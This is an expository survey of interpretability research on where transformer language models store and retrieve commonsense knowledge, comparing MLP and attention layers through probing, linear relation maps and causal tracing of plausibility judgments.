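# Where Commonsense Knowledge Sits in Transformer Language Models: The Roles of MLP and Attention Layers

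## Commonsense knowledge and the two parts of a transformer layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is a stack of identically designed layers, a dozen or so in small models and close to a hundred in some large ones. Inside each layer, an attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) transforms each token's representation separately. After training on enough text, the model can complete sentences that require a good deal of everyday knowledge, such as that soil absorbs oil, that people eat rice, and that a man can swallow a paintball but not a desk. This knowledge must be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The question is which of the two parts stores it and which brings it to the output.

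Knowing where a model stores commonsense knowledge would tell an engineer which weights to inspect or change to correct its everyday beliefs. For example, Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, found that models trained to judge plausibility could accept "a person breathing" but reject "a dentist breathing". Retraining a model to remove such errors is expensive and reveals little about their cause, as Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) note in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. Changing a few weight matrices directly would be cheaper, if engineers knew which ones to change. Researchers know far more about this for encyclopedic facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, than for commonsense knowledge. In GPT models, MLP layers dominate the recall of encyclopedic facts.

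### One token's path through a layer

Take the unfinished sentence "Soil absorbs". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention layer and m(l) is the output of the MLP layer. Since layers only add to the hidden state, it is a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

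The attention output a(l) is itself a sum over several attention heads, which work in parallel. At position i, a head assigns a weight A(i, j) to each position j up to and including i, and these weights add up to one. The head then passes the hidden state at each position through a value matrix WV and an output matrix WO, and adds up the results:

head output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) · h(j) · WV · WO

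Two other matrices, the query and key matrices, determine the weights A(i, j), and therefore which tokens a head draws on. For example, a head at "absorbs" might place 0.8 of its weight on "Soil" and 0.2 on "absorbs" itself. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from what the head adds from those tokens, which the value and output matrices determine.

The MLP layer then takes the sum h(l−1) + a(l) at one position, multiplies it by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to give m(l). No other position enters the calculation. (In some models, GPT-J among them, the two parts run side by side and the MLP layer works from h(l−1) alone. The equations here also leave out a normalization step.)

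For the example sentence, this means an MLP layer at "absorbs" can respond to soil only after an attention layer has carried information about soil to that position. Nothing at "Soil" can depend on the verb, because each position in a GPT-type model attends only to itself and earlier positions. A judgment on the whole statement "soil absorbs oil" can therefore form only at "oil" or later.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

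MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters and attention layers about one third. If knowledge lay evenly across the weights, most of it would already be in the MLP layers for that reason alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave a more specific reason to look there. Write the layer's input as x, the columns of its first matrix as k₁, k₂ and so on, and the rows of its second matrix as v₁, v₂ and so on. Without its constant terms, the layer's output is

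m = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

Each key k detects a pattern, and the product x·k is large when the input resembles that pattern. Each key has a value v, a vector that the layer adds in proportion to the match. For example, a hypothetical key might respond to texts about soil and liquids, with a value that raises the score of "absorbs".

This algebra holds for any MLP layer, but whether a trained model's keys and values mean anything is an empirical question. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, sampled ten keys from each layer, and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages for a key often just ended in the same word. In the higher layers, they tended to share a topic or a meaning. For example, passages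 that ended in a time range activated one key in layer 13, and passages about television shows activated one in layer 16.

The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers converted each value into a ranking of next tokens, the top token in layers 1 to 10 almost never matched the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small minority. Lower layers may encode their content differently, in which case a conversion designed for the final layer would garble it. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value, so the memory does not work like a table with one row per fact. The experiment also did not separate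 everyday knowledge from encyclopedic facts. Many of its clearest examples concern phrasing, such as a value that promotes "each" after "resemble".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix as a linear associative memory, instead of assigning one neuron to each memory. Multiplying the matrix by any of a set of key vectors gives approximately the matching value vector, where each key is a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons. This implies that one can edit the model by making a small change to the whole matrix to insert an association. The per-neuron account is still in everyday use, for instance in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

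### How an attention head can store content

The equations allow attention to supply information as well as move it, so supplying information need not be left to the MLP layers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors for different words are at right angles to one another. The head at "absorbs" discussed earlier places 0.8 of its weight on "Soil". If the product WV·WO leaves every vector unchanged, the head simply copies 0.8 times the vector for "soil" to the new position, and something else must supply "oil". If WV·WO instead turns the vector for "soil" into the vector for "oil", the vector for "sponge" into the vector for "water", and all other vectors into zero, the head adds 0.8 times the vector for "oil". The word "oil" occurs nowhere in the prompt, so its association with soil must come from the head's weights WV and WO.

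A single head of this kind is a crude memory. It would promote "oil" just as strongly after "Soil contains" if it gave "Soil" the same weight there. Elhage and colleagues found errors like this in small attention-only models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it cannot make what it promotes depend on the combination of words.

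Several attention heads together can do better than one. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the one right answer. In their attention-only design, a head that attends to "France" adds to the score of every answer associated with France, such as its capital and its president, and a head that attends to "capital" adds to the score of every capital. Only "Paris" receives both contributions, so it scores highest. In their other design, the heads copy "France" and "capital" to the last position, and the MLP layer maps the sum of the two to "Paris". They proved that either design can reach 100% accuracy if the number of parameters in the part that stores the facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and if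 there is enough attention capacity to filter out the irrelevant tokens. In models trained on 1,024 artificial facts, they could likewise trade MLP parameters for attention parameters with almost no loss.

This result covers only synthetic facts with single answers; Nichani and colleagues explicitly set aside relations with many answers, such as the cities of France. It shows what the architecture permits. Experiments in artificial settings suggest that training tends to store facts in the MLP layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that in models trained to memorize sequences, attention heads came to convey which sequence was present while the MLP layers stored the memories. But designers can't assume this division, because a transformer may instead memorize facts in its attention weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*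 (2025) uses a special accuracy measure to tell which has happened. Four changes to the architecture were enough to make the transformer use its MLP layer, including freezing the value and output matrices so that the attention layer could only copy.

Some evidence suggests that attention layers in ordinary pretrained models also store content, though it concerns encyclopedic facts rather than commonsense knowledge. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined cases in which an attention layer's output at the last position already had the model's final answer as its top token. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices to see which output tokens the head associates with each input token. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten strongest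 outputs for a token of the subject. The method is approximate because it feeds the head a bare word vector, while the real input is a hidden state that earlier layers have altered. A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks attention weights into smaller functional components and finds that most of the query and key components spread across all the heads in a layer.

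### How commonsense differs from encyclopedic facts

Both kinds of knowledge can be written as triples of subject, relation (or verb) and object, which makes them look more alike than they are. An encyclopedic fact concerns a named entity and usually has one right object, while commonsense knowledge concerns ordinary things and often allows several. Gupta and colleagues point out that an apple can be green, red or yellow, and that "People eat" can continue with rice, meat or bread. Checking whether the model's top answer matches a stored answer is therefore a reasonable test of a fact about the Eiffel Tower but a poor test of commonsense knowledge. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues use plausibility judgments, in which the model labels a complete statement as true or false.

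Commonsense triples also differ from facts about named entities in how much the subject narrows down the answer. "Eiffel Tower" narrows it down a great deal before the model has processed any verb, so the subject is a natural place to look for recall. "Soil" narrows it down very little, and the plausibility of "Soil absorbs oil" depends on both nouns, since replacing "soil" with "rocks" or "oil" with "fire" makes the statement implausible. A result about where models process the names of famous buildings may therefore not apply to commonsense knowledge.

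Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, observe that some plausible events never appear in text because people avoid stating the obvious, and others because they are too odd to come up. For example, a man could swallow a paintball, though this is far less typical than swallowing candy. A model is unlikely to have memorized a sentence that nobody wrote, but it might still judge the event correctly from what it has learned about sizes and throats. In line with this, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 68% to 76% by giving it human ratings of properties such as size, weight and rigidity. If language models work in a similar way, they may store no single association between men and paintballs, only weights for the properties from which the judgment follows.

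The boundary between commonsense and factual knowledge is not sharp. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts the colour of a fruit's inside as commonsense, though it is much more like a fact with one answer than the paintball example is. Much depends on the dataset, and five datasets recur in this field.

ConceptNet is a graph of triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links and a core set of 36 relations. This version focuses on the meanings of ordinary words rather than on named entities.

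*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) contains 877,000 if-then descriptions about people and events, sorted into nine types of relation. For example, if X compliments Y, Y will likely return the compliment.

PEP3k is a set of 3,062 physical events that Wang and colleagues built from 150 verbs and 450 nouns. Crowd workers labelled half of the events plausible and half implausible.

Porada and colleagues built 20Q by turning questions and answers from games of Twenty Questions into 5,096 triples. Again, half are plausible, such as "whale breathe air", and half are implausible, such as "cat hatch egg".

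CommonsenseQA, which Alon Talmor and colleagues released in 2019, is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Crowd workers wrote the questions around related concepts from ConceptNet.

### Storage, retrieval and readability

The claim that knowledge "sits" in a layer can be about storage, retrieval, or readability, and much apparent disagreement comes from confusing the three. Storage means the weights an association depends on, and retrieval is the computation that brings the association to the output. Readability is weaker than either because it requires only that an outside observer can recover the information from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it there.

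In a hypothetical example, the MLP in layer 5 responds to "Soil" by adding a vector that stands for "porous". A head in layer 20 copies this vector to the position of "absorbs", and the MLP in layer 22 uses it to raise the score for "oil". The association depends on weights in layers 5 and 22, but retrieving it also depends on the head in layer 20, which stores nothing about soil. Because the residual stream carries the vector forward, an observer can also read "porous" at the position of "Soil" in layer 10, even though layer 10 contributed nothing to it.

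Some studies test whether information can be read from a model's hidden states. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the hidden state, while others convert the state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Success shows that the information is present, but failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, since the conversion to tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledged in 2023.

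Causal tracing is a method for studying retrieval. The experimenter corrupts part of the input, restores one internal state to its clean value, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Meng and colleagues used tracing to find layers that seemed to be involved in recall, and separately studied the weights to learn how a model stores facts. Experimenters can also study retrieval by blocking attention between two positions, which tests where information travels rather than where it is located.

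Evidence about storage has to come from the weights. Weight editing changes selected weights to make the model give a new answer, and sparse-subnetwork studies switch off individual weights. A successful edit proves that those weights can change the answer, but other weights may have produced the original one. Zero ablation, which sets a component's whole output to zero, does not distinguish storage from retrieval. Removing the copying head in layer 20 would destroy the model's answer about soil, and so would removing the MLP in layer 5.

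Yao and colleagues search for circuits rather than isolated storage sites because they think attention heads and MLP layers encode knowledge jointly. A circuit is a subgraph of these components that can reproduce an answer on its own. Because it contains the whole route from input to answer, finding one does not by itself show which parts store the association and which only pass it on.

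## What can be read from each layer's hidden states

Readability is easier to test than storage or retrieval, because the experimenter only has to record a model's hidden states. The usual tool is a probe (a small trained classifier). To test whether a model's layer 10 carries information about plausibility, for instance, an experimenter runs a few thousand labelled statements through the model and saves the hidden state h at the last token of each. Training then finds weights w and a constant c for which

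p(plausible) = σ(w·h + c)

is high for plausible statements and low for implausible ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's accuracy on new statements is the result. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy by depth, and the model itself never changes.

A high probe score shows that the information can be read from the hidden state, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect from the hidden state at "soil" that the word has four letters, even if nothing the model does afterwards depends on that. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) gives the same warning, and reports that prompting the model did not always elicit what a probe could decode about complex analogies. It also cites evidence that some reported differences between layers may be artefacts of token position and training dynamics.

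Another objection is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. With enough parameters and examples, a classifier can memorize which words go with which labels, so the hidden state only needs to identify the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by giving each word a random label, which could be learned only by memorization, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scores 90% on the real task and 60% on the random one, its selectivity is 30 points. If it scores 85% on the random one, the 90% is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the property being tested. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, so the usual reply to the objection is to use a linear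 probe and report its accuracy on a control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks little like language, because it gives each word one fixed label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. For whole statements, He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, instead replaced each sentence's hidden state with a fixed random vector. If a probe does well on those vectors, the dataset contains a shortcut, and they lower the real score accordingly. Their statements include everyday knowledge, such as that a helmet (rather than a cap) can absorb shocks. In Llama and Qwen models, their probes detected grammatical correctness in earlier layers and more accurately than object properties of this kind.

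### Everyday knowledge by depth

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) is an early comparison of everyday and encyclopedic knowledge across the layers of BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018 that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. BERT's output component works only on the last layer, so Wallat and colleagues trained a separate one for every layer on ordinary Wikipedia text. They then tested how well each layer predicted the missing word in 12,514 everyday statements from ConceptNet, such as "Rocks are ___" (solid), and in about 34,000 encyclopedic statements from the T-REx dataset, such as "The capital of Germany is ___".

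Few answers were readable in the lower layers, and the number grew steeply after layer 8. The last layer ranked the expected word first for 15% of the ConceptNet statements and 29% of the T-REx ones. But about a third of the ConceptNet answers that were readable in at least one layer were no longer readable in the last, compared with 18% for T-REx. Looking only at the output would therefore underestimate BERT's everyday knowledge more than its encyclopedic knowledge. The ConceptNet scores are probably too low in every layer, since reasonable completions such as "Rocks are heavy" count as errors. Part of the steep growth near the end would also be expected from any model whose last layers specialize in filling blanks, because the test consists of filling blanks.

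Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained linear probes on every layer of nine newer models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. One of their datasets, CommonClaim, contains statements that people labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. It covers everyday knowledge, with statements such as the false claim that a chicken has two right wings, and general knowledge about things like salmon. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models already understand CommonClaim in their shallow layers, because accuracy hardly changes with depth. In the 28-layer Gemma-7B, the probes' accuracy is 74% at the first layer and 76% at the last.

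That conclusion isn't justified, because the first-layer probe gave nearly every statement the same label. It was right 74% of the time because that label was the more common one. Its F1 score of 0.05 reflects this, since F1 is low when a classifier misses most cases of one label. AUC is a better measure here. It is the probability that the probe scores a random statement with one label above a random statement with the other, and guessing gives 0.5 however common either label is.

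| Depth in Gemma-7B | CommonClaim (common knowledge) | Cities (encyclopedic) | Counterfact (encyclopedic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 67% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 83% | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Last layer | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

By this measure, common knowledge becomes more readable until about halfway through the model, as the encyclopedic facts in Counterfact do, and then stays level. In Gemma-2B, where accuracy and F1 nearly agree, accuracy also rises, from 58% at the first layer to 67% around the middle. Even the best scores on CommonClaim are low, perhaps more because of the labels than the models. Whether something is common knowledge is a matter of opinion, unlike a factual question such as whether Zagreb is in Japan.

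Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested everyday physical knowledge more directly in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They sorted events into four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the hidden state at one sentence's final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a single direction v. They then classified the more plausible of two new sentences as the one whose hidden state has the larger dot product with v. The control-task objection is weaker here than against a trained classifier because averaging leaves little room for memorization.

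In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from other datasets at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence, and sometimes much better. They also beat random directions. The distinctions became readable in a consistent order through the layers: first inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible. So the depth at which "plausibility" appears depends on how fine a distinction the experimenter tests. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that adding these directions to the hidden states changes what the models write, which a probe alone could not show.

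### Attention and MLP outputs probed separately

A hidden state is a running sum, so these results can't show which part of a layer supplied the information. One experiment tested the parts separately in Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model. The experimenter gave the model short texts such as "An apple" for 300 objects and recorded the attention output, the MLP output and the full hidden state at the last token for every layer. For each of 20 common properties, such as being edible, the experimenter then used a classifier to predict which objects have the property.

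Accuracy from the MLP outputs and from the full hidden states peaked in layers 2 to 7, declined through the middle of the model, and rose again in the last few layers. The peak came later when the label depended on two things. It was around layer 11 for whether an object is likely to be found in a given scene, and in layers 8 to 12 for whether an animal would eat a particular food.

The early peak is weak evidence that the early MLP layers store what apples are like. An MLP layer computes its output from the hidden state, so if the vector for "apple" already distinguishes food from furniture before layer 1, the MLP output can carry the same distinction even if the layer added nothing. The later peak for pairs is not very surprising either, since attention must first combine information about the two things.

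In the larger model Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations between two items were most readable in two ranges, around layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The dip between them was clearest in the attention outputs. Qwen-2.5-72B also had two peaks, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. Both attention and MLP outputs are therefore informative about relational knowledge, and it is probably a mistake to look for a single "commonsense layer".

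### Relations as linear maps

Probes usually need many labelled examples. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found a way to read a relation from the model's own computation instead. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, after some middle or early layer, and let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. Between the two lie many layers of attention and MLP computation. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for one fixed relation, all of it amounts to roughly

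o = Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. They estimate W from eight examples. For each, they calculate how much every number in o would change if one nudged each number in s slightly; this table of rates of change is called the Jacobian. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of what remains, o − Ws, with each example's own Jacobian in place of W. In practice this W is too small, so they multiply it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

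Take the relation between a fruit and its outside colour. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that hidden states had two numbers instead of GPT-J's 4,096, and that the two numbers in o were the scores for "red" and "yellow". Suppose also that the eight example fruits gave a W that doubles both numbers, and b = (0.1, 0.3). For a new fruit, lemon, with s = (0.2, 0.8), the map gives

o = (2 × 0.2 + 0.1, 2 × 0.8 + 0.3) = (0.5, 1.9)

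and therefore predicts "yellow". If the full model also answers "yellow", the map has succeeded on this fruit. Its faithfulness is the share of new subjects on which the two agree. Hernandez and colleagues compare the map with the model's own answer, so it doesn't matter here that many fruits come in several colours.

They applied this to 47 relations, of which 26 are factual, 8 commonsense, and the rest linguistic or about social stereotypes. (Yao and colleagues later searched for circuits using the same relations.) In GPT-J, average faithfulness works out at 0.64 for the commonsense relations and 0.48 for the factual ones. Everyday knowledge looks easier to read, but the number of possible answers differs greatly:

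| Relation | Kind | Possible answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance and its phase of matter | commonsense | 3 | 0.87 |
| Fruit and its outside colour | commonsense | 9 | 0.78 |
| Fruit and its inside colour | commonsense | 6 | 0.65 |
| Athlete and sport | encyclopedic | 5 | 0.76 |
| Musician and instrument | encyclopedic | 6 | 0.59 |
| Occupation and place of work | commonsense | 24 | 0.55 |
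| Country and capital | encyclopedic | 24 | 0.88 |
| Tool and its task | commonsense | 51 | 0.29 |
| Person and father | encyclopedic | 968 | 0.07 |

The commonsense average is higher mainly because the factual set includes relations like a person's father, which have hundreds of possible answers. Among relations with few answers, commonsense and factual relations score about the same. Scores still vary between relations with the same number of answers. Capitals are much easier to read than places of work, though each has 24. The commonsense average also rests on little data, with only about 12 fruits in each test of outside colour. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) adds that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the map repeatedly give the same default answer, a particular concern when there are only a few possible colours.

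There is also some doubt about what the maps represent. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for a fruit's inside and outside colour each did about as well on the other's task as on their own, though each scored only about 0.3 in this experiment, which counted correct answers rather than agreement with the model. Each map seems to extract a colour associated with the fruit, without distinguishing its skin from its flesh.

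Later work on why some relations are more readable than others has concentrated on named entities. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied 28 such relations in OLMo-3-7B. They could largely predict faithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.74) from how strongly the subject's hidden state already favoured the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for", which doesn't specify a relation. If the same holds for everyday knowledge, which nobody has shown, a lemon's colour should be easy to read from the hidden state for "lemon", while an occupation's workplace might depend more on the rest of the sentence.

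A hidden state may contain the answer even when faithfulness is low. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and a different training objective, and found linear encoding of factual answers where the Jacobian method had reported none. How well the map works also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the prompt contained only the name followed directly by the sport, the map kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word. Maps from the bare word vectors did worse than maps from later hidden states, so the early layers add something useful.

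Unlike an ordinary probe, the map can also be run backwards to test whether the model uses the information the map extracts. In the lemon example, suppose the model's final state for strawberry is (1.7, 0.5). This differs from lemon's by (1.2, −1.4), and undoing the doubling gives a change to s of (0.6, −0.7). Adding this change to lemon's hidden state should make the model answer "red". In GPT-J, such edits produced the intended answer 83% of the time for outside colour and 94% for places of work, using hidden states from layer 5 of 28. This is causal evidence that everyday associations pass through the subject's position early in the model. But because the edit changes the whole hidden state, it doesn't show whether attention or MLP layers put the associations there.

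## Causal tracing of plausibility judgments

Causal tracing can help separate the contributions of attention and MLP layers, which the edits by Hernandez and colleagues could not do. It compares three runs of the same model.

### The three runs

Take the statement "Soil absorbs oil" and a model trained to follow each statement with "True" or "False". In the clean run, the model processes the statement normally while the experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of the correct label, here "True". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vector for "Soil" before the first layer, so that the model can no longer tell which word it was. The restored run starts with the same noise, but at one position and after one layer the experimenter swaps in the hidden state from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual. Two differences summarize the result:

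total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an invented example, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.45 in the corrupted run, and restoring the state of "Soil" after layer 5 raises the corrupted-run probability to 0.70. The total effect is 0.35, and the indirect effect of that one state is 0.25. If the indirect effect of the subject's state after layer 5 is 0.15 for "Sunglasses block sun", the average indirect effect (AIE) for that position and layer is 0.20 over the two statements. Repeating the calculation for every position and layer shows where restoring a clean state has the largest effect.

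Severing then tests whether the effect depends on the MLP or the attention outputs. The experimenter again restores the state of "Soil" after layer 5, but keeps all MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. If the probability of "True" now rises only to 0.50, the indirect effect has dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, so most of it depended on later MLP layers processing the clean state. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead might leave the indirect effect at 0.23.

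Neither test shows everything the model needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that restoring a clean state tests whether the state is sufficient to recover the answer, not whether it is necessary. Severing also affects only the position of the restored state. Attention heads at the end of the sentence can still read from "Soil", so a small drop after severing attention doesn't mean the model could do without attention.

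### Encyclopedic facts in GPT models

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They traced 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% after they added noise to the subject's name. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the name raised this probability most at layer 15, by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

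Meng and colleagues then restored attention or MLP outputs instead of whole hidden states. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where it recovered about 8 points around layer 32. When they severed the MLP layers, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept it. Severing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. They infer that MLP layers in the middle of the model add known properties to the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

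Other models show a similar pattern for encyclopedic facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) severed the MLP layers of the 28-layer GPT-J, which greatly reduced the effect up to about layer 8. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. MLP layers again dominated at the last subject token, in early to middle layers, while attention did so later, at the answer position.

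Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. GPT-2 XL's recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric", the last token of the name. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many peaks outside layers 4 to 9, including some in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

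Attention may also matter more in some models than in GPT-2. In GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first layers had a more noticeable effect at the last subject token. They suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that the models have fewer layers and so must combine the parts of a name within one or two of them.

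### Plausibility judgments in GPT-2

Gupta and colleagues applied causal tracing to commonsense knowledge in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, using the datasets PEP3k and 20Q. They first used GPT-3 to turn triples such as "man swallow paintball" into ordinary sentences, then traced the probability of the correct label, "True" or "False". Because plausibility depends on the whole event, they corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in separate experiments.

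Without further training, GPT-2 XL correctly labelled 51.30% of 306 statements from PEP3k and 51.87% of 507 from 20Q, where guessing would give about 50%. Its traces were chaotic and showed no clear location. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other statements from the same datasets, 1,225 from PEP3k and 2,006 from 20Q. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the held-out statements rose to 77.12% for PEP3k and 73.96% for 20Q, and its traces now had strong peaks. The traces used only statements that the model had labelled correctly, of which there were 236 for the fine-tuned model on PEP3k.

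The lack of localization in the untuned model is weak evidence about where its knowledge is. A model that guesses gives the right label about the same probability whether or not the subject is corrupted, so the total effect is close to zero and restoring a state can recover almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues expected this, which is why they compared the two versions of the model.

In the fine-tuned models, restoring late layers at the last token had a large effect, as it must, because the model reads its answer from there. The interesting peaks were in earlier layers at the corrupted words. On PEP3k, the AIE at the last token of each word peaked at these layers:

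| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The general pattern was the same on 20Q. The later peak at the object makes sense, since the model can't combine all three words before that position.

When Gupta and colleagues severed the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL by holding their outputs at the corrupted values, early-layer states at the corrupted words lost much of their effect. They conclude that plausibility judgments depend on early MLP layers, unlike encyclopedic facts, for which the middle layers matter.

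The evidence that MLP layers matter for plausibility judgments is stronger than the evidence that the layers involved are earlier than those for facts. In GPT-2 XL, the object's peak at layer 12 is close to the peak at layer 15 for facts. GPT-J's critical MLP layers for facts, 3 to 8 of 28, are proportionally about as early as the peaks in the table. The contrast therefore comes mainly from the subject and verb in GPT-2 XL.

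The method itself also partly causes the high effects in early layers. An everyday noun such as "man" is often a single token, so restoring its vector before the first layer removes all the noise, and the indirect effect there equals the total effect regardless of what the model has learned. The effect should still be high a few layers later, because other positions have had little chance to copy information from the corrupted token. "Space Needle" has several tokens, and restoring the last one leaves the others corrupted. Shorter subjects alone could therefore make everyday knowledge appear to be stored in earlier layers than encyclopedic facts.

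The comparison between attention and MLP layers is also fairer at the object than at the first noun of a sentence. At the first noun, attention can draw on little except the noun itself and perhaps an article, so severing it can hardly matter. At the object, attention can bring in the subject and the verb, which makes the result more informative. The object's trace also had a small extra peak in the very first layers. That peak may have nothing to do with plausibility, since Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly influences its output on any task.

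### Noise, restoration windows and probabilities

The height of a peak depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Gupta and colleagues used random noise, as Meng and colleagues had. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum") on 145 pairs of encyclopedic prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared with swapping. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

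Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and so disrupts its mechanisms as well as removing information. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. Meng and colleagues got similar traces from noise with different distributions, which is some reassurance but doesn't answer the objection, because every version still used noise.

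Noise may cause a further problem for plausibility judgments. The right label for "Trees kick balls" is "False", and the model may well still answer "False" when noise makes "trees" unrecognizable, leaving little to restore. The average effect might then mostly reflect plausible statements. Replacing "soil" with "rocks" in "Soil absorbs oil" would avoid this, because it changes the right label and leaves an ordinary sentence. It would also make the trace more specific to what distinguishes soil from rocks.

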